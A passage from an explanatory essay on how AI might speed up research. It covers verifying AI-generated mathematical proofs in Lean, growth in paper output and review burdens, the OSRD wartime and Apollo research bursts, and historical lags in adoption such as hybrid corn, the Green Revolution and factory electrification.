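Other mathematicians could not get as far as checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, had a better experience and thought the papers he looked at cited others' work more carefully than before.

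### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean removes most of this labour when a proof has been written in it, but a human still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release in which the manuscript's theorem applies only to two-dimensional structures of a certain kind, but the Lean version omits that condition. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that Lean can also accept a file whose main theorem depends on a placeholder where a proof should be.

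The same problem affected OpenAI's best-known result, a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Outsiders took four weeks to discover that the two texts differed.

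Mismatches between a theorem and its formal translation are fairly common even in careful work. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents translated 20 papers on optimisation into Lean, and reviewers judged 21 of the 494 uncorrected statements unfaithful, about 4%. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and found that 7 of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

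Checking statements still takes far less work than checking proofs. *LeanReviewBench* mentions a project whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, of which a person needs to read only 14. If each of the 14 independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, there is about a 44% chance that at least one is, but a mathematician can read them all in an afternoon.

The extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers more than 160 years old. He had found it with the company's AI, and he published about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean said the next day that it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. The code is too long for any human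 to read in full, so for now the whole proof can only be checked by machine.

Committees of experts are studying some of OpenAI's other results. In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page argument private while five physicists studied it. OpenAI published another claim, about the limits of fast algorithms, with a Lean proof. The group examining that claim includes two of the people who framed the original hypothesis. Its members are unpaid and have stressed that their involvement does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, had just recommended against choosing reviewers in advance, because it gives a few people early access and lends their reputation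 to the company. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also restates the older rule that authors should understand and verify their own arguments. OpenAI's model can't take responsibility in that way, and no person at the company could have understood and verified the arguments in 722 papers.

AI is also making it easier to check results, which is the best reason to think the backlog may be temporary. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that a search for counterexamples found major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics preprints posted before August 2026, but in 1.5% of 137 posted in August and September. Many colleagues have told him they now run drafts through an AI model before posting. The 1.5% is two papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but minor errors also roughly halved. Castillo-Ramirez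 (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real.

Finding errors is easier than certifying that none remain. Liu describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error, and then his group's checker found one. A clean AI review therefore makes a mistake less likely, but nobody has measured well by how much. A Lean proof of the right statement comes close to ruling out a mistake.

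### Which theorems are worth having

Even a correct theorem may not matter. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested AI on ordinary open problems instead of the ones companies choose to announce. They gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent preprints, in up to three passes that typically cost less than $2 each. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by a fresh copy of the same model. No expert reviewed them, and a model may well miss its own kind of mistake, so the share that is correct is probably lower.

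Many of the counterexamples were also simple. Of those from the first two passes that survived the check, about 60% were standard objects that a specialist would try first. Some seemed to work because a condition had been accidentally left out of the conjecture. One answer refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Such an answer corrects the wording of a problem but may not advance the subject. The models produced more demanding arguments in the third pass, after the easy cases were gone.

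Novelty has to be checked too. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as reported in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but the episode shows how easily a count of "solved problems" can mislead. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, so that the 372 families can be compared with the total number attempted.

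Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, since they reuse the ideas in a proof more often than the result. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Guardian that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's results from the summer of 2026. Mathematicians quickly absorbed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which showed that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. A large advance on Hadamard matrices a month later gave no clue to how it was found. Both are correct as far as anyone knows, but only the Jacobian result made further research easier. In the idea production function, a proof that nobody understands may add very little to A.

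### More papers and the same number of referees

Most scientists encounter AI as a writing tool. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to spot abstracts probably written with a language model's help, then compared each author's output before and after the first such abstract with that of authors who had none. Output rose by about 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). The gains were largest, at up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English takes them the most time.

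The comparison has limits. An author may start using a language model because several papers are nearly ready, and the detector misses people who edit the model's text heavily. The data also stop in mid-2024, before AI could do much research itself, so the figures reflect faster writing more than faster discovery.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Among papers written with AI, the relationship reversed. Editors and referees had been using good writing as a rough sign of careful work, and it no longer helps them. Making text easier to generate directly made good papers harder to select, an effect that ordinary bottleneck models leave out.

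Referees already had more to read. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to about 21,600 in 2025. Each paper needs several reviewers, so conferences have asked authors to review and recruited less experienced people. AI could take over some of this work, as it has begun to do in mathematics. In most other fields, though, a referee judges whether an experiment happened as described and whether it matters, and no tool can check either the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

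*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. These are comparisons between different people, and ambitious or well-funded scientists are probably quicker to adopt new methods, so AI explains only part of the differences.

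Across whole fields, however, the range of topics studied was about 4.6% narrower in AI-assisted research, and follow-up papers engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data, where it works best, and away from questions nobody has gathered data on yet. That shift can greatly help a researcher's career while the field explores less. The 4.6% figure is small and comes from a period when people still chose nearly all the topics. If AI begins to choose topics too, the narrowing could grow or reverse, depending on whether developers reward it for tackling questions with little data.

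## Wartime research and the space race as bursts of research

Drug-screening robots and AI proof-writers each sped up one stage of research, but the slower stages then held back the results. In the Second World War and again in the race to the Moon, the United States government paid for a burst of work at every stage at once, from the laboratory to the factory. Economists can now trace the consequences of both for decades afterwards.

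### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

Before 1940, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Universities relied on foundations and industry, and many academics feared that they would lose their freedom if they took public money. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for research on weapons. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and took projects further towards production.

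For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) transcribed the records of every contract signed by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in the Second World War. There were 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. In the First World War, the government had pulled scientists out of their laboratories, but OSRD paid universities and firms to do the research themselves. Its largest projects, however, gathered people from around the country in new central laboratories. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent times and nearly twice the Cold War peak.

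OSRD worked with the armed forces to choose projects that would help win the current war. It therefore put the atomic bomb, on which the United States would hold a monopoly for four years, ahead of advanced rockets, which it saw as weapons for a future war. It also considered whether a project was technically feasible, because good researchers were scarcer than money. It gave little thought to what civilians might buy after the war. These priorities changed the direction of research sharply. Radar and related radio devices accounted for 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940, but 6.6% of OSRD's.

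### Radar and penicillin

Researchers already knew that short radio waves would allow radar sets small enough for aircraft and sharp enough to pick out a submarine's conning tower, but nobody could generate the waves with enough power. In September 1940 a British delegation brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that could. Within weeks, MIT was setting up the Radiation Laboratory to design radar sets around it. Academic physicists ran the laboratory, working alongside engineers from manufacturing firms and officers from the armed forces. The laboratory had small batches built for urgent use while companies such as Western Electric and Raytheon prepared to make sets in quantity.

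MIT's history of the laboratory, which Gross and Sampat quote, claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was describing its own work and may be exaggerating, but the claim suggests that research in this one field moved at about five times its normal pace.

Penicillin shows even more clearly where the effort went. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and by early 1941 a team at Oxford had purified enough of the drug to treat a patient. The patient improved, then relapsed and died when the supply ran out. The obstacle was production, since the mould grew only in a thin layer on the surface of its broth and made very little of the drug.

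That summer two of the Oxford scientists took the mould to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its staff raised the yield by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, and later found a far more productive strain on a mouldy cantaloupe. OSRD's medical committee organised clinical trials, rationed the drug among them and encouraged competing drug companies to share what they learned. Engineers worked out how to grow the mould throughout a deep tank of stirred, aerated liquid, and in March 1944 Pfizer opened a large plant that used the method. American output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945.

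OSRD also backed an attempt to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, which looked promising but failed. Chemists did not manage a full synthesis until 1957. Because the government paid for both synthesis and fermentation, the failure of one did not delay the drug, but a private company would have had trouble justifying the expense.

In the task model's terms, OSRD spent its money on the bottleneck. The molecule had been known for over a decade, and generating more candidates would not have helped. Combinatorial chemistry later increased the number of candidates 800-fold without speeding up the slow steps.

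### What happened to the places that did the research

Gross and Sampat look for long-run effects by dividing the country into clusters. A cluster is one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster, they calculate the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD funded. They compare the yearly number of patents in more and less heavily funded clusters from 1930 to 1970. Patenting in the two groups had grown at the same rate before 1940, so a gap that opened later could be an effect of the wartime money.

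In Middlesex, OSRD funded 45% of the communications patents filed in those years. Communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell to about its pre-war level when the war ended, and rose sharply again in the 1950s. By 1965 it was more than ten times that pre-war level.

Other clusters followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gross and Sampat report that a cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They appear to have taken these figures directly from the coefficients of a regression in logarithms, and an exact doubling gives increases closer to 15% and 23%. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 60% more patents a year than unfunded ones, depending on the estimate.

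A programme that closed in the 1940s was therefore having a larger effect in 1970 than in 1950. Over that time, other firms moved into the clusters, new ones started up, and patents cited local work more often. Economists call this agglomeration: once a place has skilled people, suppliers and laboratories in a new field, it attracts more of them. Patents that cite OSRD's own patents do not account for the growth, and neither do the later patents of OSRD's contractors. Postwar government research money does not explain it either, since clusters that received little grew about as much as those that received a lot.

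The benefits went entirely to counties that were already in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. They were about twice as large where there was a leading university, and most came from electronics.

By one estimate, 1980 employment in the electrical industries was roughly 90% higher in counties where the industry had patents funded by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) than in counties where it had none. The number of new firms also rose more in counties where OSRD-funded patents made up a larger share of all patents, and the gap widened each decade until the 1970s.

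### What the wartime comparison cannot show

These comparisons between places measure how far funded clusters pulled ahead of the rest, not how much the country gained. If a firm moved its laboratory from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap would widen even though the total stayed the same. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that they cannot separate new jobs from jobs that other places lost. They also find that patenting declined after the war in the clusters with the smallest OSRD shares, which suggests that some invention moved.

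OSRD may also have picked technologies that were about to boom anyway. The main comparison accounts for nationwide swings in total patenting but not for a boom in one technology, and electronics did very well everywhere in the few decades after 1945. Gross and Sampat answer that military need, not commercial promise, determined the choices. They also find a 40% effect by 1970 within electronics alone, and compare American patenting with that of Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the fields that OSRD funded most heavily rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries.

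The international comparison is good evidence that the war changed the direction of American research, but weaker evidence that it raised the total amount of research, because it measures growth in heavily funded fields relative to other fields in the same country. A country that only moved inventors from machinery into electronics would show the same result.

The employment figures are also limited because they come from 1980 alone, with no pre-war figures for comparison. None of these indicators measures productivity. Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research may help explain the rapid growth of the post-war decades, but they do not test this.

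### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Congress created NASA the following year, and in 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing within the decade. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the program's economic results, reports that NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices. The 1966 budget was 4.4% of federal spending and over five times the total value of OSRD's wartime contracts. NASA's workforce, including contractors' employees, grew from about 41,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. Universities supplied only 1.7% of that workforce, and ten companies received nearly 70% of the contract money.

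NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at what it needed. Those firms might have grown without the Moon programme, so comparing them with others could exaggerate its effect. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to identify what spaceflight requires, independently of NASA's choices. Soviet engineers had to solve the same physical problems but had no reason to favour technologies in which American firms excelled.

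The economists compared the technical vocabulary of those reports with American patents from before 1958. They counted an industry in a county as capable of space work if its patents closely matched the Soviet technologies. They then compared capable and less capable places before and after Sputnik, both in space industries (electronics and transport equipment, which includes aircraft) and in other industries. The sample covers 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992.

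In an interview published as the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that employment, output and capital in the capable counties' space industries grew by 35% to 50%. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms grew without becoming noticeably more productive. Whalley adds that the effects in the late 1980s were not much larger than in the 1960s, so there is no sign that the benefits were merely delayed.

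Kantor and Whalley summarise the space programme's effect with the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar the government spends. They estimate it at about 0.3, while Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as typical for general government spending. The abstract of their final paper, *Moonshot* (2025), describes the programme's economic effects as "only modest".

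The size of the multiplier is less certain than it looks. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 version of the same study for a large multiplier and faster productivity growth in space counties. The 2023 version has a multiplier of 1.6, four fifths lower, and no detectable local gains in productivity, so the estimate evidently depends on choices about data and method. The comparison with ordinary government spending changed less. The Moon programme did no better in either version, and in 2023 Kantor and Whalley compared their 1.6 with estimates of 1.8 to 2.0 for ordinary spending.

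Their method also misses some benefits. They note that it excludes NASA's own research centres, universities, foreign countries and everything outside manufacturing. More importantly, ideas are nonrival, so the most valuable ones may spread everywhere. The space programme helped speed up the development of integrated circuits and digital communications. If better circuits helped factories in every county equally, a comparison between counties would show no effect.

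Studies that follow research money over longer periods find larger returns. Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth* reports an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens that government research outside defence, including work by NASA and the health and science agencies, produced 20% to 25% of American productivity growth since the war. Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, uses 70 years of data on firms and finds that a 1% fall in the spillovers from public research lowers firms' productivity growth by 0.03% to 0.08%.

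Kantor attributes the gap to the kind of research, arguing that the Moon programme put existing ideas together faster and produced little new knowledge that could spill over. This is probably part of the answer, but OSRD's research was also mostly applied, and the clusters it funded kept growing for decades. A better explanation may be that OSRD worked in fields that hardly existed before the war, where a few hundred experienced people could start an industry, while NASA mostly bought from large companies in established fields. The studies also measured different outcomes, and nobody has tested whether the OSRD clusters became more productive or only larger.

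### What the bursts displaced

Neither study measures the research that scientists would have done otherwise, so the cost has to come from indirect signs.

The war effort seems to have substantially reduced other invention. Applications for American patents fell by about a quarter between 1940 and 1943, and did not pass their pre-war level until 1945. Government-funded invention was surging at the time, so other invention must have fallen further. Part of the decline had causes other than OSRD, since the armed forces drafted engineers and factories ran short of materials. In Gross and Sampat's data, private patenting held up about as well in heavily funded clusters as in lightly funded ones, so OSRD's work does not seem to have crowded out private invention nearby.

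The loss of students may have mattered more. In *Science, The Endless Frontier* (1945), his report on postwar research, Bush cited estimates that the war had deprived the United States of about 150,000 science and technology graduates, and that by 1955 the country would be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees. A burst that takes people out of training speeds up research partly by reducing how much can be done in the following decade.

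In the 1960s there was no draft of scientists on that scale, but NASA was competing for a limited supply of them. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*, notes that total American R&D was just under 3% of GDP, and government paid for about two thirds of it. NASA's budget peaked at over 0.7% of GDP, equal to about a quarter of total R&D. Training an engineer takes years, so some of the engineers must have come from other work. Inventors in space industries moved towards the counties with space contracts, though Kantor and Whalley calculate that these moves were too small to make the national effect differ much from the local one.

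The multiplier of 0.3 may also reflect displacement. A dollar of contracts raised local output by only 30 cents. Some of the other 70 cents paid for parts made elsewhere, and some probably paid for work that displaced what the same engineers and plants would have done for other customers. Nobody has estimated how much of the displaced work was research.

### Did the effects fade?

In the growth model, a temporary burst of research leaves technology ahead of its old path, but growth then runs below normal as the lead shrinks. If the whole economy had made 25 years of progress in five, as MIT claimed for radar, technology would have been 22% ahead in 1945 and 11% ahead in 1970, assuming the earlier example's 1% normal growth and β of 3.1.

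The wartime clusters' lead in patenting instead widened over the same 25 years. This is consistent with the model, which assumes that research effort returns to its old path after the burst. In these places it didn't, because firms and inventors kept arriving. The burst permanently raised S in electronics around Boston, and a permanent rise in S should have lasting effects. The model's prediction is about the whole country, and Gross and Sampat's data cannot show whether total effort rose or only moved.

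The space-race results are also a weak test. Space industries remained larger through 1992, but NASA was still spending money, and the study found no productivity gain that could have faded. So the wartime evidence mainly qualifies the model by showing that a temporary burst can still change which problems researchers work on, and where, for a generation.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

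AI could match the suddenness of these episodes. OSRD took five years to build whole fields, and NASA's workforce grew tenfold in five years. Both cases suggest that research can keep the direction set during a burst after the burst ends. Military need set that direction in the 1940s, but with AI it may depend on which fields have available data and results that are easy to check, as the narrowing of topics in AI-assisted science already suggests.

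The wartime and space bursts relied on money and on people drawn from other work. Using AI systems as researchers does not leave a university department short of teachers, so displacement should be smaller, though AI still competes for chips, laboratory space and patients for trials. However, the long-lasting effects of OSRD seem to have depended on people. Scientists learned a new field at the Radiation Laboratory, stayed in Boston, and worked for or founded companies there. If AI systems do most of the learning, fewer people will carry the experience into new firms. A model can be copied anywhere along with what it has learned, so the gains might spread more widely and create fewer local clusters.

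Both bursts also had a single rich buyer, the government. The armed forces wanted every radar set and every dose of penicillin, and cared more about delivery dates than prices. A drug company could build deep tanks in 1943 knowing it could sell the output. The buyer also connected laboratories to factories and users, which Gross and Sampat think may have been essential to what followed. Today, the developer of an AI-designed drug or material has to find its own customers. Pethokoukis notes that the government and business shares of American R&D funding have reversed since the 1960s, with business now paying for about two thirds. Businesses stop paying when a product does not sell. A government could again be the buyer for vaccines or power stations, but hardly for everything AI might invent.

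Finally, much of the basic science was already there. Fleming's discovery of penicillin was 13 years old when the mould reached Peoria, chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Moon programme relied on rockets and electronics that engineers already understood. These bursts used up a backlog of neglected ideas. An AI burst could begin the same way, by working through old findings that nobody had time to follow up. The wartime record is a fair guide to how fast that phase could go with ample funding, but a much weaker guide to how fast AI could find new science once the backlog runs low.

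## How long discoveries take to raise productivity

Penicillin went from a laboratory in Peoria to mass production in under three years because the American government paid for every step at once. Most discoveries take far longer to reach the people who could use them. A discovery adds nothing to total factor productivity until someone turns it into a working product, regulators approve it if approval is required, a company builds a plant to make it, and customers buy it and learn to use it.

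### From the laboratory to the customer

Drugs take especially long to reach the market. The trade association BIO, which studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, put the average time from the first human trial to American approval at 10.5 years. Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and the regulator's review 1.3. Even if regulators approved every application on the day it arrived, the average would fall by only about an eighth.

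AI could shorten the review by preparing and checking documents, and it could shorten the trials by finding suitable patients sooner. But it can't shorten the wait in a trial that measures how many patients are alive after three years. To avoid that wait, researchers need an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival, such as a change in the blood, and they have to run trials to prove that it does.

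New products may also need new factories and more electricity. Chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years each, while Chinese companies often finish a reactor in about six. Physical limits therefore explain only part of Vogtle's construction time.

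Solar farms go up much faster but have to wait for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared with under two years in 2008. Much of that time goes to studying how each project would affect the grid, which is mostly calculation, so AI could plausibly shorten it a lot. AI would do less to shorten the wait for large transformers and turbines, whose manufacturers have long backlogs.

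### Hybrid corn

Adoption can take years even when a product needs no approval and the customer has nothing to build. Breeders make hybrid corn by fertilising plants with their own pollen for several generations and then crossing unrelated lines. The best crosses yield about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. The modern method dates from 1918, but seed companies did not sell hybrids on a large scale until the early 1930s.

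Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described how the seed spread by fitting an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and district:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b·t)))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling that P eventually approaches, b sets how fast P rises, and a sets the starting date. Adoption is slow at first, fastest around the midpoint, and slow again near the ceiling. P takes four years to rise from 12% to 88% of K if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5.

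The starting dates varied most. Griliches took an area's start to be the year when hybrids reached 10% of its corn land. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a summary for scientists, gives 1936 for parts of Iowa and some time after 1948 for parts of Alabama and Georgia. Griliches calls hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". Each hybrid suits a particular climate and length of growing season, so breeders had to start again for each region. The South started later partly because good southern hybrids did not appear until the mid-1940s.

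Seed companies developed hybrid corn first for the places where they could sell the most seed. The rank correlation between an area's starting date and the density of its corn acreage is about 0.7, and about 0.9 when the Southeast is excluded. Public research stations also mattered. The stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began early, and hybrids spread north faster than south.

Once good hybrid corn seed was on sale, how quickly farmers adopted it depended on how profitable it was. A 20% gain adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only four on land that yields 20. A larger gain is also easier to notice, which matters because a corn farmer can run only one test a year. Almost no farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time. By 1959 hybrids' share of corn land was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of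 Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were often unprofitable.

Griliches argues that these economic differences explain most of the variation between areas, whereas sociologists had stressed farmers' education and status. He concedes that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. His best evidence comes from the dry western areas, where farmers were not especially poor but still adopted slowly.

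AI could have helped most by making hybrid corn available sooner. Breeding hybrids for Alabama was a research task, and cheaper research would have made small markets worth serving earlier. Farmers would still have needed several harvests to trust the new seed.

### The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution began with a burst of research on the food crops of poor countries. In the early 1960s, breeders at a new international institute in the Philippines were making over 2,500 crosses between rice varieties a year, while India's national programme made a few dozen. The best-known varieties from the institute and a related wheat programme in Mexico were short and stiff-stemmed, so they could carry heavy grain and take large doses of fertiliser without falling over. Both released varieties to the developing world in 1965, and farmers could save the seed and share it with neighbours. By 1977–78,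 high-yielding wheat covered about two thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

Countries with better harvests may grow faster for other reasons, such as better government. To isolate the effect of the seeds, *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) uses the fact that new varieties of different crops came out at different times. It first compares crops within the same country and year, which removes the effects of weather, tractors and policies that affect all crops alike. Before the first new variety of a crop was released, the crop's yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after the release, they were 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after forty years they were 75% higher.

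They then combine these gains with the mix of crops each country grew in the early 1960s. A country that depended on rice and wheat could expect a large early gain, and one that depended on millet or cassava a small or late one. The predicted gain in yields therefore does not depend on what the country did later. By 2010 it averaged 44% across the developing countries in the sample.

Countries that had specialised in rice, wheat and maize began to grow faster than others about ten years after 1965, with no clear difference in growth before then. Gollin and colleagues estimate that each 1% rise in predicted yields raised income per person by 2.75% multiplied by the share of workers in farming. If that share was 70%, a 44% gain in yields would double income per person. The effect is so large partly because people left farms for more productive work. Birth rates also fell, leaving fewer children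 per working adult, which accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

*Two Blades of Grass* estimates that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, and its population 223 million higher. The total loss by then would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Without any Green Revolution, income per person would have been about half its actual level, but the paper treats this case as implausible because other breeders would probably have made the same advances eventually.

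The 17% figure is the closest thing in the historical record to an estimate of the economic value of bringing discoveries forward by a decade, but it is uncertain. The method assumes that nothing else after 1965 favoured countries that grew rice and wheat. Several Asian economies in that group, including South Korea, also industrialised rapidly for reasons that had little to do with seeds. Checking that countries followed similar paths before 1965 cannot rule out the effect of these later changes.

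The pace of the gains is better established. A roughly hundredfold rise in the number of crosses raised yields by only 9% in the first decade, because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and later varieties improved on the first ones. Rice, wheat and maize gained first because their breeders could start from plants that rich countries had been improving for decades. Breeders of cassava, sweet potato and millet had to do the earlier research themselves, and those crops gained later and usually less.

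### Factories built for steam

Electric motors took longer still, because a factory is much harder to replace than seed. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Motors were driving some machinery by the early 1880s, but *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) puts their share of factory power at under 5% in 1899. That share took about two more decades to reach half.

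Many owners first attached electric motors to the existing shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory's layout unchanged. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in lighter buildings that did not have to hold up heavy shafts. They could also stop one section for changes without stopping the rest.

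David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that discoveries were slow to raise productivity mainly because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old factory costs $80 a unit to run. A new one would cost $60 a unit to run, plus $30 a unit to pay for the building, for a total of $90. The owner will build the new factory only when the old one wears out or the business needs to expand. If owners replace 3% of the remaining old factories each year, replacing half of them takes about 23 years.

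High power prices also held factories back until 1914–17, when large regional power stations began to sell electricity much more cheaply. Investment boomed in the 1920s, and companies built new plants around the electric motor. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Devine (1983) reports a smaller increase in the growth of output per hour of factory work, from 1.3% a year before 1919 to 3.1% afterwards.

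Electricity may not explain the whole gain in productivity. David and Wright point out that the United States cut off mass immigration from Europe at about the same time, and real hourly wages in industry rose by 50% to 70% over a decade. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. A factory with a fast, continuous flow of materials needs reliable workers, so electrification and the new employment practices reinforced each other, and it is hard to say how much electricity alone would have raised productivity.

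### The productivity J-curve

Economists may also misjudge when a new technology brings gains, because official statistics miss much of the investment needed to use it. Statisticians count a company's new warehouse as output, but when the company spends a year redesigning its work and retraining its staff, they mostly count only the cost.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves ten of them off production for two years to reorganise its work around a new technology. Measured output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are also making something of value. In the third year the ten return to production and the new methods let all 100 workers make 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28%. That overstates the improvement in technology, because some of the extra output is a return on the two years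 of unmeasured investment.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, call this dip and rise the J-curve. They apply it to computers and estimate that by the end of 2017, total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher than official figures indicated. If that gap had built up over thirty years, official figures would have understated annual growth by about half a percentage point. They infer the size of the hidden investment partly from the stock market value of firms that own more computers and software. If investors overvalued those firms, the estimate is too high.

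The J-curve helps to explain a slow start, but people can also use it to excuse one. A company whose reorganisation fails shows the same early dip as one whose reorganisation later succeeds, so a fall in productivity after a new technology arrives is not by itself evidence that a rise will follow.

### When discoveries arrive faster than firms can use them

In all these cases, firms and farmers could eventually keep up with the pace of discovery, but in a sudden burst they might not. Suppose an industry can develop 12 discoveries a year, and 10 arrive. If arrivals jump tenfold to 100, the industry still develops only 12, and the backlog grows by 88 a year. After a decade, 880 discoveries are waiting, enough for more than 70 years of work.

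Companies do not have to take discoveries in the order they arrive, so a queue is the worst case. Most inventions are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. If the best 12 of every 100 account for half of the total value, a company that could identify them would get about five times as much value each year as before the burst. If it chose at random, it would get 1.2 times as much. The benefit of a burst therefore depends heavily on how well companies can predict which discoveries will succeed, and AI might improve those predictions.

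Companies may also delay buying a new machine if they expect a better one soon. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves $20,000 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 8%, those savings are worth $250,000 today, so buying now yields a net gain of $150,000. If next year's machine costs the same and saves 2% more, waiting for it is worth only about $144,000 today, and the company should buy now. If it saves 20% more, waiting is worth about $185,000. In this example, the company does better to wait if next year's machine increases the savings by more than about 5%.

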